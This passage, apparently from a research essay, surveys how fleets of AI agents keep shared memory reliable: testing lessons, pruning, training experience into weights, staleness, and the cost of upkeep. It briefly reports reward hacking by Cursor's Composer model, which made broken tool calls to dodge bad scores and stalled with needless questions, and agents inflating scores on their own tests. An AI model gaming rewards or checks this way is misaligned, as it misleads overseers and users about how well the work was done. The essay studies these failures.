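Suppose the shop tests the lesson as SkillCommit does, by repeating the failed release on a test copy of the shop with the lesson in the prompt. The network is working again, so the release succeeds and the lesson passes. Repeating the release without the lesson would expose the mistake, because it would also succeed. This control matters less on He and Yang's benchmarks, where most failures come from faulty reasoning rather than temporary faults.

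A check like SELM's should reject the lesson if it is proposed alone, since it doesn't improve the agents' results. But SELM can add up to five skills in one update, so a useless one could pass the check alongside four useful ones.

Once the lesson is in the store, the rules in SkillOps do not trigger a repair, because the lesson has no duplicate and the releases that use it rarely fail. The low failure rate also gives it a high utility score. Deleting unused lessons would remove it only if releases were rare, and would then also remove the correct notes about releases.

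A scheduled clean-up is more likely to catch the mistake, because the model also reads transcripts. If they include the original session, the model may notice the network error. If they include only later releases, they will show a series of successes with the cache off, and the model may state the lesson more firmly than before. A link to the original session would also reveal the network error, but only if an agent opened it. Withholding the lesson at random would show that it is wrong, because releases would succeed just as often with the cache on.

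Version history and provenance become useful only after somebody has found the mistake. Maintainers can then trace the lesson to the entries that seemed to confirm it, the release checklist that repeats it, and the script that now switches off the cache automatically. They can correct all of these, but they can't undo the slow page loads that customers have already experienced.

The March note about "make test" was true when the agent wrote it, so no check at admission could have caught it. Somebody has to check it again after the code changes.

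### How strong the evidence is

The strongest evidence is for testing changes before accepting them. Two separate teams removed such tests from otherwise unchanged systems, and both systems did much worse. One answered ten fewer of 45 questions correctly, and the other's score fell by 14 percentage points. Both teams had reliable answers to test against, which companies often have for code but seldom for advice about customers.

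The evidence for pruning is weaker but still useful. Deleting unused lessons brought a modest gain in a controlled comparison, though each library served one agent working on one problem. Rule-based cleaning takes so little compute that it is worth trying even for a gain of a point or two. Merging lessons has helped when a model did it once and cautiously, but it most clearly risks losing the conditions that make a lesson true.

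Published scores for complete memory systems are weaker evidence of which practice helps. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) points out that the figures for five well-known systems, including one that lets unused memories fade, come from separate runs rather than paired tests. A paired test gives two versions of a system the same questions and compares their answers one by one, so a lucky run or an easier set of questions is less likely to look like an improvement.

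The case for version histories, rollback, read-only layers and tracing derived entries rests mainly on long experience with databases and ordinary software. These are sensible precautions, and a version history requires little more than storage. The usual benchmarks can't show the value of these precautions because they measure how many tasks an agent completes and end before anyone discovers that an old entry was wrong and has to repair what followed from it.

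## Moving pooled experience into model weights

Even when a shared memory is well kept, agents have to find, read and trust its entries. A company that can train its model can instead change the weights, so that the model acts on what earlier instances learned without reading any entries. Anyone who agrees with Patel that no notes could teach someone to play the saxophone will expect more from training than from better upkeep of the memory.

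### Two ways to train experience in

The simpler method is fine-tuning on successful runs. The company collects trajectories of tasks that went well and splits them into steps, each pairing what the agent saw, x, with what it did next, a. Training makes those actions more likely in those situations by reducing the average of

−log π(a | x)

where π(a | x) is the probability that the model gives to action a after seeing x. Training often leaves the original weights alone and changes only an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the software adds to them. Fine-tuning copies every action in a run, including the ones that had nothing to do with its success.

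Context distillation copies the effect of notes instead. Two copies of the model get the same question, but only one of them, the teacher, has the notes in its prompt. Each copy gives a probability to every possible next token, and training changes the other copy, the student, to reduce the gap

Σ p_T(v) log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v. Suppose somebody asks how to run all of the online shop's tests, and treat each possible command as one token. With the July note, the teacher gives "make test-all" 90% and "make test" 10%. The student gives them 5% and 95%, so the gap is about 2.4. When training has raised the student's 5% to 80%, the gap is 0.04, and the student answers almost as if it had read the note.

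An agent doesn't have to search for knowledge that has been trained into its weights, so near-duplicate entries can't crowd out the one it needs. Every instance gets the knowledge as soon as it loads the new weights. But the July note has a date, an author and a source, and a maintainer can correct it in seconds. After training, the same fact is spread across weights that also encode other things, so nobody can easily look it up, see how old it is or delete only that fact. The shop also needs access to the weights or a provider willing to train them, and many customers of commercial models have neither.

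### The same memory in two places

*Externalise the Memory*, an October 2026 study by Cheng-Yin Tu of Nikon's American research company, compares the two places using a simulated robot arm. Tu pre-registered the study, recording its hypotheses and main tests before training began.

The model Gemma-4-31B has to bring the arm within 5 cm of a cube, using camera images. A teacher version of the model looked up lessons from similar past attempts, each with a picture of how that attempt started. Tu trained four adapters on the teacher's runs, with training text that included the lessons, the teacher's reasoning, both or neither. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts.

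| Training text | Without memory | With the teacher's memory attached |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 25% | 53% |
| Actions and lessons | 19% | 55% |
| Actions and reasoning | 15% | 49% |
| Actions, reasoning and lessons | 26% | 53% |
| No adapter | 22% (different starting positions) | 48% |

Training on everything gained one point over training on actions alone. Attaching the memory to the adapter trained on actions and reasoning gained 34 points and brought it level with the teacher. That adapter was the weakest of the four, so the 34 points somewhat overstate the memory's benefit. The comparison Tu had registered, 49% against the fully trained adapter's 26%, still gives a gap of 23 points, too large to be plausibly due to chance. Once the memory was attached, having an adapter made no detectable difference.

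The one-point result is weaker evidence against training than it looks. The adapter trained on actions alone also learned from a teacher that was using its memory, so the comparison measures only what the written reasoning and lessons added. The test was also too small for a gap under about 14 points to count as significant. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that memory can move into weights, but did not say it had been refuted.

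Tu explains the results by distinguishing corrections that hold on average from corrections that depend on the situation. Without memory, the model's first move aimed about 11 cm to one side on average. The four adapters had all learned to aim 7 to 8 cm to that side, close to the teacher's average. With the memory attached, the average offset fell to 3 cm and the aim varied more between attempts, as expected if the agent was adjusting to each cube. An average correction can be useless when situations differ. If half the cubes need the arm to go 5 cm further left and half need it to go 5 cm further right, the average correction is zero.

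Tu goes further and argues that weights can only replace a situation-dependent correction with a constant. That may be true of these adapters, but not of weights in general, because a network gives different outputs for different inputs. Tu acknowledges that a larger adapter, or one trained on more than the 992 successful steps used here, might have learned the situation-dependent correction.

On a harder task with a two-armed robot, attaching the memory raised success only from 14% to 20%, which could be chance. That memory held 100 records instead of 547, and the agent consulted it only at the start of an attempt. The attempts that succeeded only with the memory began about 14 cm from the target, compared with 22 cm for those that failed with and without it. Both tasks involve reaching for a target. The attached memory also included pictures, while the training text had only words, so the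 two methods did not give the agent quite the same information.

### Which experience belongs where

A comparison on phone apps suggests that neither place is best for everything. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, divided agents' experience into four kinds of item:

- A locator records where a button or field is on the screen.
- A procedure is a short series of actions that recurs within one type of task.
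- A state fact is a condition that must hold before an action will work.
- A lesson pairs an action that failed with the one that later worked in the same situation.

They gave each model the same items either as notes or through training, then tested it on new tasks in MobileGym, a simulated phone. The table averages three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Recurrence is how often an item comes up in other types of task in the same app. Dependence is

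1 − (agreement in roughly similar situations / agreement in nearly identical ones)

If a procedure's next step is the same 90% of the time in nearly identical situations and 36% of the time in roughly similar ones, its dependence is 0.6.

| Item | Recurrence | Dependence | Training compared with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locators | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 points |
| Lessons | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 points |
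| State facts | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 points |
| Procedures | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 points |

Wu and colleagues fitted a rule to these results. With r for recurrence and κ for dependence, an item belongs in the weights if

11.29r − 5.73κ − 1.28 > 0

When fitted without one family of models, the rule still predicted whether items would do better in the weights or as notes for that family, and all 24 predictions were correct. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each of the four kinds of item behaved similarly in every family. A better test split the lessons and state facts into a half that recurs often and a half that recurs less. As the rule predicted, the more frequent items did better in the weights and the less frequent ones did better as notes.

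Storing each kind of item where it worked better raised the average success rate to 33%, compared with 28% to 29% when everything was stored in one place and 19% with no experience. Fine-tuning on whole successful runs reached only 20%. The form of the experience accounted for most of the difference, since training only the locators into the weights added nearly seven points.

The results agree with Tu's for procedures and state facts, which depend heavily on the situation. The results for lessons are harder to reconcile, because Tu's lessons helped only as notes. Tu suggests that the phone agents' lessons may be general rules. Another possible explanation, based on the table, is that these lessons recur more often than state facts, which gives training more examples, even though they depend on the situation almost as much. Copying every procedure eight times in the training data had a similar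 effect and nearly closed the gap with notes. A large fleet produces much of this repetition on its own, so the case for training should strengthen as more agents pool their experience.

That holds best for copies of one model. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on procedures from a different family of models, its success rate fell by 7.5 points, although reading the same procedures as notes raised it by 3.6. Notes also worked better after an upgrade to the 32-billion-parameter version, which gained 3.2 points from reading the 8B model's procedures but lost 1.4 from training on them. A company that replaces its model twice a year would have to train each new model on its experience, preferably using runs by that model.

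### When trained-in knowledge goes out of date

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of memory in *Harness the Memory* and found that memory trained into model weights did badly on facts that change. In a test where later facts replace earlier ones, Qwen3-32B with trained-in memory scored between 17% and 22% however long the history was, while the score with one store of written skills rose from 32% to 51% as the history grew. Training did relatively well on household tasks, where the useful experience is mostly about how to act. The success rate was 30% after training, compared with 22% without memory and 32% with the best written store. But with 134 tasks, the improvement over no memory could be due to chance, and the smaller Qwen3-8B did slightly worse after training.

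Wu and colleagues tested staleness more directly by training models on one version of some apps and testing them on a newer version. The outdated training lowered success by 8.4 points compared with the untrained model, while up-to-date notes without training raised it by 3.3. Even with the notes, models with outdated training scored 3 to 13 points below untrained models with the notes.

The items that recurred most were the hardest to correct. Where the old and new versions required different actions, models followed the new note in 52% of cases for items that seldom recur and 43% for items that recur often. For the frequent items, they took neither action 36% of the time. So the experience best suited to the weights is also the hardest to correct with a later note. If the shop trained "make test" into its model in May, a note in July might not be enough to change what the model does.

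### Training again and again

A fleet of agents needs repeated rounds of training to keep learning, and each round can overwrite what the agents learned in earlier ones. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) reports that context distillation from the student model's own attempts worked well for one round, but performance collapsed when the cycle was repeated.

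Collapse isn't inevitable. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, had a model write its own practice questions about a text and answer them with the text in view. They then trained it to give the same answers without the text. They measure success as the share of the text's benefit that survives:

(score after training − original score) / (score with the text − original score)

After training on 50 facts one at a time, a 14-billion-parameter model kept 88.9% of the benefit and 99.8% of its performance on other tests. The best existing method for editing facts kept 28.5% of the benefit.

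Cortex depends on rehearsal. Before each update, the model answers questions about earlier facts, and its answers are added to the new training data. With rehearsal, accuracy on the first 25 facts was still above 96% after 25 further updates. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5% in one version of Cortex and 8.0% in another. Both versions had frozen the weights added by earlier updates, but later updates still changed the answers because the model uses all the added weights together when it responds.

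The 50 facts were chosen to be compatible, so no update had to overturn an earlier one. As with updates in notes, knowing a fact didn't mean being able to use it. The better version answered 95% of direct questions correctly, but only 49% of those that required a further inference.

Results for agents' experience were more erratic. On household tasks, one model did better after training than with the written experience in its prompt. On customer-service tasks, another model scored 60.3% with no experience and 64.7% with it in the prompt. After training, it scored 62.0% with one version of Cortex and 56.3% with the other. In one household test, both versions recovered about all of the benefit, but one kept 95% of the model's other abilities and the other only 23%, a difference that testing only the new skill would not have shown.

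Zhang and colleagues tried to delete knowledge of a particular subject from models by training them to stop answering questions about it. The models' scores on related subjects fell by 9 to 20 points out of 100. Zhang and colleagues add that a model that no longer gives an answer may still have the knowledge in its weights.

### Removing a note only after a test

A hybrid system can keep the notes until training makes them unnecessary. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built one in *ENGRAM*, with two gates that treat each skill separately.

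The admission gate selects a skill for training if the agent already performs it well enough, or if a stronger model has supplied at least two successful demonstrations. The second condition lets the agent learn things it can't yet do. Removing that condition lowered success on household tasks from 90.3% to 85.8%.

The release gate decides which records agents no longer need. It gives questions held back from training to the retrained model without notes and to the original model with notes. If their scores are W and M, the records for a skill leave the searchable store only when

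W − M ≥ δ and W > α

Here δ is the required margin, which can be slightly negative, and α is a minimum score. The minimum matters because a retrained model can beat a poor original and still be unreliable.

The main test of this gate used 600 records for answering questions that combine several sources, sorted into five skills. With a minimum score of 50%, three skills passed. Of the other two, one did worse than the original model with notes, and one improved but stayed below the minimum. The next table compares ways of removing records, all with the same retrained model. The score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

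| What leaves the searchable store | Records left | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 71.1 |
| Records for skills that passed | 269 | 70.9 |
| The same number, chosen at random | 269 | 67.6 |
| Nearly everything, straight after training | 13 | 66.8 |

Finishing a training run is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned its training data. Removing more than half the records through the gate barely lowered performance, whereas removing them without a test lowered it by over four points. Notes stayed useful after training. On household tasks, the original model with notes succeeded 82.1% of the time, the trained model without notes 85.1%, and the full system 90.3%. The trained model without notes read less than half as much text per task as the original model with notes.

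ENGRAM's gate checks once whether the model has absorbed a record, and it doesn't check whether the record is true. Most of the 600 records came from official training examples, and the main experiments updated the weights only once. If a fact changes after its record is released from the store, correcting the record won't help agents, because they no longer retrieve it. Yang and colleagues keep released records in an archive, which a company could use to retrain the model, but they warn that removing a record from the store doesn't erase it from the weights.

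### A model retrained every few hours

Retraining on pooled experience already happens in a commercial product. The programming-tool company Cursor described a system that uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train its coding agent, Composer, on users' interactions with it. The system produces a new version every five hours. Cursor argues for training on real work because users are harder to simulate than computers. For its separate code-completion model, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

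According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's account, users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to exploit the reward. It sometimes made broken tool calls to avoid a bad score, and it put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Wrong lessons like these reach every user with the next version. Engineers can't delete them as they would a bad note, so they have to change the reward and train again.

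Cursor's loop shows that thousands of users' experience can reach every copy of a model within hours. It improves behavior that matters to most users, such as when the model makes a suggestion, but it can teach the model little about any one workplace. Zhang and colleagues imagine two connected loops. Central training would improve a shared model, and local learning would adapt it to each workplace. The general lessons learned by the local copies would then be used to train the next shared model.

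### Which kinds of decay remain

Training on pooled experience spares agents from having to find and read entries. It also prevents lost updates if one process trains on everybody's records. But contradictory records still do harm. Suppose seven runs used "make test", three later runs used its replacement, "make test-all", and nothing in the agent's situation distinguishes them. The fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model gives the old command a 70% probability and the new one 30%, so the model would learn to be wrong most of the time. Wrong lessons have the same effect when many runs repeat them. *EvolveR* (2025) tried training an agent directly on its own lessons, attributed the poor result to noise in the training signal, and suggested weighing each lesson's relevance before training.

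The most dependable way to remove a bad lesson from the weights is to retrain the original model on corrected records. The company must therefore still curate a store of records, keeping their dates and provenance and finding the bad ones, and corrections reach agents only after the next training run. Present evidence suggests that storing experience in weights removes the decay caused by retrieval but mostly moves the decay caused by false and outdated content into the weights, where it is harder to see. Weights suit skills that are needed repeatedly and seldom change, but even then each new round of training puts older skills at some risk.

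Researchers could settle more of this by extending the test with two versions of the same apps over a long project history. One group of agents would get a fleet's records as notes, another would be retrained on them weekly from the original model, and a third would use a hybrid with a release gate, all with the same total computing budget. After each change to the project, researchers would count how many tasks the agents attempted before their success rate recovered, and check whether skills unrelated to the change got worse. They should also plant a few false lessons and record how much work it takes to remove each one. If the trained agents recovered about as quickly as those with notes and lost no older skills, moving experience into weights would avoid the decay. If they recovered only after engineers had found and corrected the records behind the error, the written store would still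 be just as necessary, even though the agents saw less of it.

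## Whether upkeep can keep pace with a growing population of agents

Training can move some skills into a model's weights, but companies will still want to keep changeable facts and uncertain lessons in a written store where somebody can correct them. They will have to maintain that store, and a thousand agents add to it much faster than thirty do.

### Numbers and neglect

A simple model, not taken from any study, separates the effect of a large population from the effect of poor upkeep. Agents write w entries a week, and a share e of these are wrong from the start. Each week, a share s of the valid entries goes stale, and maintainers remove a share r of the bad entries, whether wrong or stale. V is the number of valid entries, and B is the number of bad ones.

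The store gains (1 − e)w valid entries a week and loses sV of them. V stops changing when the two are equal:

V = (1 − e)w / s

Each week ew new entries are bad from the start, and sV old ones go stale. Once V has levelled off, sV equals (1 − e)w, so bad entries appear at a total rate of ew + (1 − e)w = w. In the long run, one entry goes bad for every entry that agents write. Maintainers remove rB of them a week, so B levels off when rB = w:

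B = w / r

The valid share of the store is V / (V + B). Both parts contain w, which cancels out:

valid share = (1 − e)r / ((1 − e)r + s)

With e = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the share is 82% if r = 0.1 and 47% if r = 0.02. Both figures are the same whether there are thirty agents or thirty thousand.

But keeping r constant takes more work as the fleet grows, because maintainers eventually have to remove w entries a week. Suppose they can remove only K a week. Bad entries appear at a rate that rises towards w, so if w is greater than K, their number eventually grows by w − K every week. The number of valid entries still levels off, so the valid share falls towards zero.

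The next table shows this for K = 110, with the same e and s. The store starts empty, and maintainers recognise every bad entry immediately.

| Entries written a week | Valid after one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 96% | 73% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% | 19% |

At 200 entries a week, the maintainers keep up for about eight months, because few entries have had time to go stale. A company that checked after six months would think it was doing enough upkeep.

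A large population of agents damages a shared store only when upkeep doesn't grow along with writing. A company can avoid this by always assigning the same share of its agents to upkeep, provided a check takes no more work in a large store than in a small one. Opening a build file to confirm a test command takes the same work in either, but searching for contradictions takes more in a large store, because doubling the entries roughly quadruples the pairs to compare.

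In this model, writing entries more carefully helps little. If agents never wrote a wrong entry, the valid share would rise only from 82% to 83%, because nine tenths of the bad entries are stale. The model treats all bad entries as equally harmful and equally easy to find, but false lessons are often harder to find than stale facts. It also leaves out copying, which would raise e as the store got worse.

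### The price of checking

With 100 new entries a week and r = 0.1, the store settles at 4,500 valid entries and 1,000 bad ones. Maintainers who pick entries at random have to check a tenth of the store every week. That is 550 entries, or five to six checks for each new entry.

Choosing what to check can greatly reduce the work of upkeep. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) tested an agent that had to split a limited number of actions between doing its tasks and rechecking its notes. The agent ran on the small model Qwen3-8B and had 26 notes about a simulated world, all true at the start. Then paths closed and prices changed without warning. Without upkeep, the agent succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a true note, but on only 6.3% of those that relied on a stale one. A bigger store without upkeep barely changed overall success (51.2% against 51.1%).

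ERRAND, their method, estimates the value of checking a note as

min{qℓ, (1 − q)g}

Here q is the probability that the note is stale, ℓ is the loss from acting on a stale note, and g is the gain missed by ignoring a valid one. If ℓ and g are both 1, a check is worth 0.5 when q is 0.5, but only 0.02 when q is 0.02 or 0.98. ERRAND also accounts for how often the agent uses the note and how long the answer will stay useful, and it checks only when the resulting value justifies the actions the check requires.

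With up to 12 checking actions allowed per hundred steps, the agent's overall success was 71.9% using ERRAND and 61.9% using a policy that rechecked notes without weighing the effort. Without the limit, ERRAND used 11% of steps for checking, while the other policy used 70.7% and still did 4.5 percentage points worse than ERRAND had done with the limit. An agent that uses 11% of its steps for upkeep has to get about 12% more done in each remaining step to make up for the lost steps, which is plausible where stale notes do this much damage.

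Even with a perfect list of the stale notes, a policy that withheld them reached only 53.8%, because the agent had nothing to use in their place. Maintainers therefore have to remove stale notes and also find replacements, a step the simple model leaves out.

Agents also check notes without extra work when they use them and see whether they work. A larger fleet uses each note more often, so r could rise with the population for popular notes. This doesn't help with notes that fail silently, such as the online shop's March note about "make test", or with notes that agents rarely use.

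New entries also make upkeep harder because they have no track record. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed an official registry of tool servers that agents can connect to, which grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in 89 days. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would have caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, four times as many as chance. But it would have caught only about 10% of all the servers whose descriptions changed, because roughly half of those were new arrivals.

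Nobody yet knows what good upkeep costs in a working company. Ding and colleagues note that cost studies of agent memory have mostly left out the expense of tracking provenance, carrying deletions through to derived entries, and rolling back changes.

### Agents as curators

A growing fleet can supply its own maintainers, so r depends on how good their judgement is. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested whether agents check the right notes. Each agent inherited six notes and could open the source records behind two of them. One note was a warning not to repeat a discount because it had lost customers. In half the runs, a later record withdrew that warning, but an agent could see that record only by opening the note's source.

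Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI opened that source in about one in five runs. When the warning was out of date, they followed it 77% of the time. Ten other models went against the current record in 63% of such runs.

The agents judged well once they saw the evidence. When the researcher replaced one of the two sources they chose to check with the right one, the six models decided in line with the current record in 145 of 150 runs, up from 34. In a related test, adding one sentence that told agents to prioritize notes that rule out an action worked about as well. That advice suited the test, because such a note was the stale one, and it would help less elsewhere. Agents opened the right source in 89% of runs when they had four checks and 17% when they had two. When upkeep is scarce, agents may therefore also check the wrong notes.

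Curators can delete good entries by mistake. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, labelled entries as current or outdated and hid the outdated ones from three models. This raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points when all the labels were correct, but lowered it by about 18 points when about half were wrong. To improve accuracy, more than 67% to 76% of the labels had to be correct, depending on the model. Hiding a current entry did more harm than keeping an outdated one. At an error rate of 20%, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 18 points when the mistakes kept outdated entries, but only 5 when they hid current ones.

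Such mistakes are easy to miss because they barely change the share of entries that are valid. Suppose curators in the simple model inspect a tenth of the store each week and misjudge one in ten of the entries they inspect. In the first week, they correctly delete 90 bad entries and wrongly delete 45 valid ones. In the long run, the number of valid entries falls by a third, from 4,500 to 3,000, but the valid share falls only from 82% to 79%.

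Curators who rewrite entries can also add errors. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks in which the second undid the first, such as splitting a ledger by category and merging it again. A perfect editor would end with the original document. After 20 edits, even the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. In the simple model, rewriting valid entries acts like extra staleness, and would spoil some of them even if nothing in the world changed.

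Many memory systems also can't delete something when told to. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that a request to forget changed nothing in most of the stores it tested, while some systems forgot or withheld more than the user asked.

### How agents age after deployment

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tracked how ten memory systems lost reliability over time. They generated 50-session histories for six types of assistant, including ones for a project manager and a software developer. At ten points between sessions 8 and 50, they froze the memory, asked the agent the same questions, and scored its answers against a key.

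They call the deterioration "aging" and distinguish four forms. Compression is the loss of facts when memory is written or rewritten. Interference occurs when similar entries crowd out a fact that is still stored. Revision errors occur when the agent gives an old version of a fact that has changed. Maintenance errors are further losses caused by an event such as replacing the model that keeps the memory. The table shows the first three forms for some of the systems, with the figure for GPT-4o-mini first in each pair and the figure for the much newer GPT-6 Luna second.

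| Memory | Facts lost from the store | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records with a search | 0% / 0% | 37 / 37 points | 57% / 54% |
| Notebook the model edits itself | 76% / 9% | 17 / 3 points | 50% / 6% |
| Summary of older sessions | 88% / 97% | 16 / 17 points | 19% / 4% |
| SimpleMem | 8% / 0% | 29 / 11 points | 43% / 9% |
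| Mem0 | 10% / 8% | 29 / 18 points | 87% / 35% |

A stronger model helped only with the work it did itself. GPT-6 Luna kept a far better notebook than GPT-4o-mini, which deleted 86 notes in one update and left five. But GPT-6 Luna did little better with raw records, because a separate search program chose what it saw. It couldn't make the summary work either, because the researchers limited the summary to about 2% of the length of the history it covered.

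To find out where an answer went wrong, Zhu and colleagues repeated the question under two improved conditions. In one, a perfect search gave the agent everything relevant from its own store. If this fixed the answer, the fault was in retrieval. In the other, the agent received the relevant passages of the original conversations. If only this fixed the answer, the fault was in writing to the store. If neither did, the agent had failed to use what it was given.

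In one case, six systems made the same mistake, naming the wrong bank because they confused the user's budgeting app with a friend's. Perfect search corrected only three of them. The other three had never stored the connection properly and needed the original text.

Replacing the model that maintains a memory can make the memory lose more facts, even when the new model is stronger. Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a summary from Haiku 4.5 at session 30. By session 50, the summary had lost 64 percentage points more of its early facts than it would have under the old model. The same change barely affected stores that kept separate records. The histories were artificial and each agent served one user, so these results concern the quality of upkeep, not the effect of having many writers.

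### Limits that better models should ease

Careless writing and poor selection are the problems most likely to shrink. The notebook results show how quickly a model can improve at keeping its own notes. Models have also become better at editing. In tests by Laban and colleagues, documents scored 15 out of 100 after 20 edits by GPT-4o, 48 with GPT-5 and 72 with GPT-5.4. Nakayashiki's models already reasoned well when they had the right record, and mainly needed a better idea of where to look.

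Leading models given full control of their notes still did worse after hundreds of updates than at their best. A more capable model also doesn't always write notes that are easier to use. In one of Murshed's tests, a larger model merged facts into long career histories, and the agent reading them answered 61% of questions correctly, compared with 83% when it read a smaller model's short notes. Some of the wrong answers came from histories that ran past the date the question was about, so the test may exaggerate the harm.

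### Limits that may last

An agent can't record a change that hasn't happened yet, however carefully it writes. Better models could notice changes sooner, or decide not to store facts that won't last. Search engines have a similar problem keeping their copies of web pages up to date. According to *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020), the best policy is often to ignore pages that change too frequently. Agents could likewise look up a volatile price each time they need it instead of storing it. A changing world therefore creates continuing work more than it creates a barrier, except where agents have no source to consult.

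Lessons without a clear outcome are harder to test. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, show that testing works well when results are easy to verify. Their system writes each lesson with the conditions under which it applies, then tries it on tasks it should help with, similar-looking tasks where it shouldn't apply, and tasks the agent could already do. Only 3.6% of the lessons it accepted turned out to be harmful. But like other tests before admission, this one needs an outcome that an outside check can confirm, which advice such as "be more formal with this client" doesn't have.

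Agents might write their own tests for such advice. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that agents can raise their scores on these tests without getting better at the real task. Stronger agents were more reliable, so this problem may shrink for work that agents can simulate. It should last longest for work that can only be tested by waiting for a real outcome, such as whether a customer stays for another year.

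Some advice is correct only in the setting it came from. Tang and colleagues found that broad lessons did more harm outside their original setting than specific ones, and that narrowing a lesson could remove much of the harm while keeping the benefit. Better models should get better at stating where a lesson applies, but they can't make one company's approval rules apply at another. Pooling this kind of knowledge more widely therefore brings little benefit, however capable the models are.

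### What this means for a population of human-level agents

Human institutions also lose and corrupt knowledge when people retire, records are misfiled or nobody remembers why a rule exists, but they keep learning. Agents as capable as people could presumably manage at least as well, and they have the labour to check far more of what they write. The remaining limits are more likely to slow or divide their learning than to stop it.

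In the simple model, if agents add 100 entries a week and 2% of valid entries go stale each week, the store levels off at 4,500 valid entries. After that, each new valid entry only replaces one that has gone stale. A larger population raises that level, but less than proportionally if the agents are copies that keep finding the same things. Longer-lasting knowledge raises it too. If only 0.2% of valid entries went stale each week, the store could hold 45,000. Agents working on mathematics or general engineering methods could therefore accumulate knowledge for much longer than agents tracking prices and company procedures.

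Slow outcomes also limit how fast agents can learn. If it takes a year to find out whether a sales approach keeps customers, a million agents can try thousands of approaches at once, but they must still wait a year for the first results.

Agents would learn in smaller groups when advice applies only locally. If a million agents worked in 10,000 companies, all of them could share a fact about a programming language, but only about a hundred would share a given company's conventions. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes boundaries of this kind between private and common memory. Like a read-only shared layer, these boundaries slow the spread of useful lessons as well as mistakes, but they leave each group with a store small enough to maintain.
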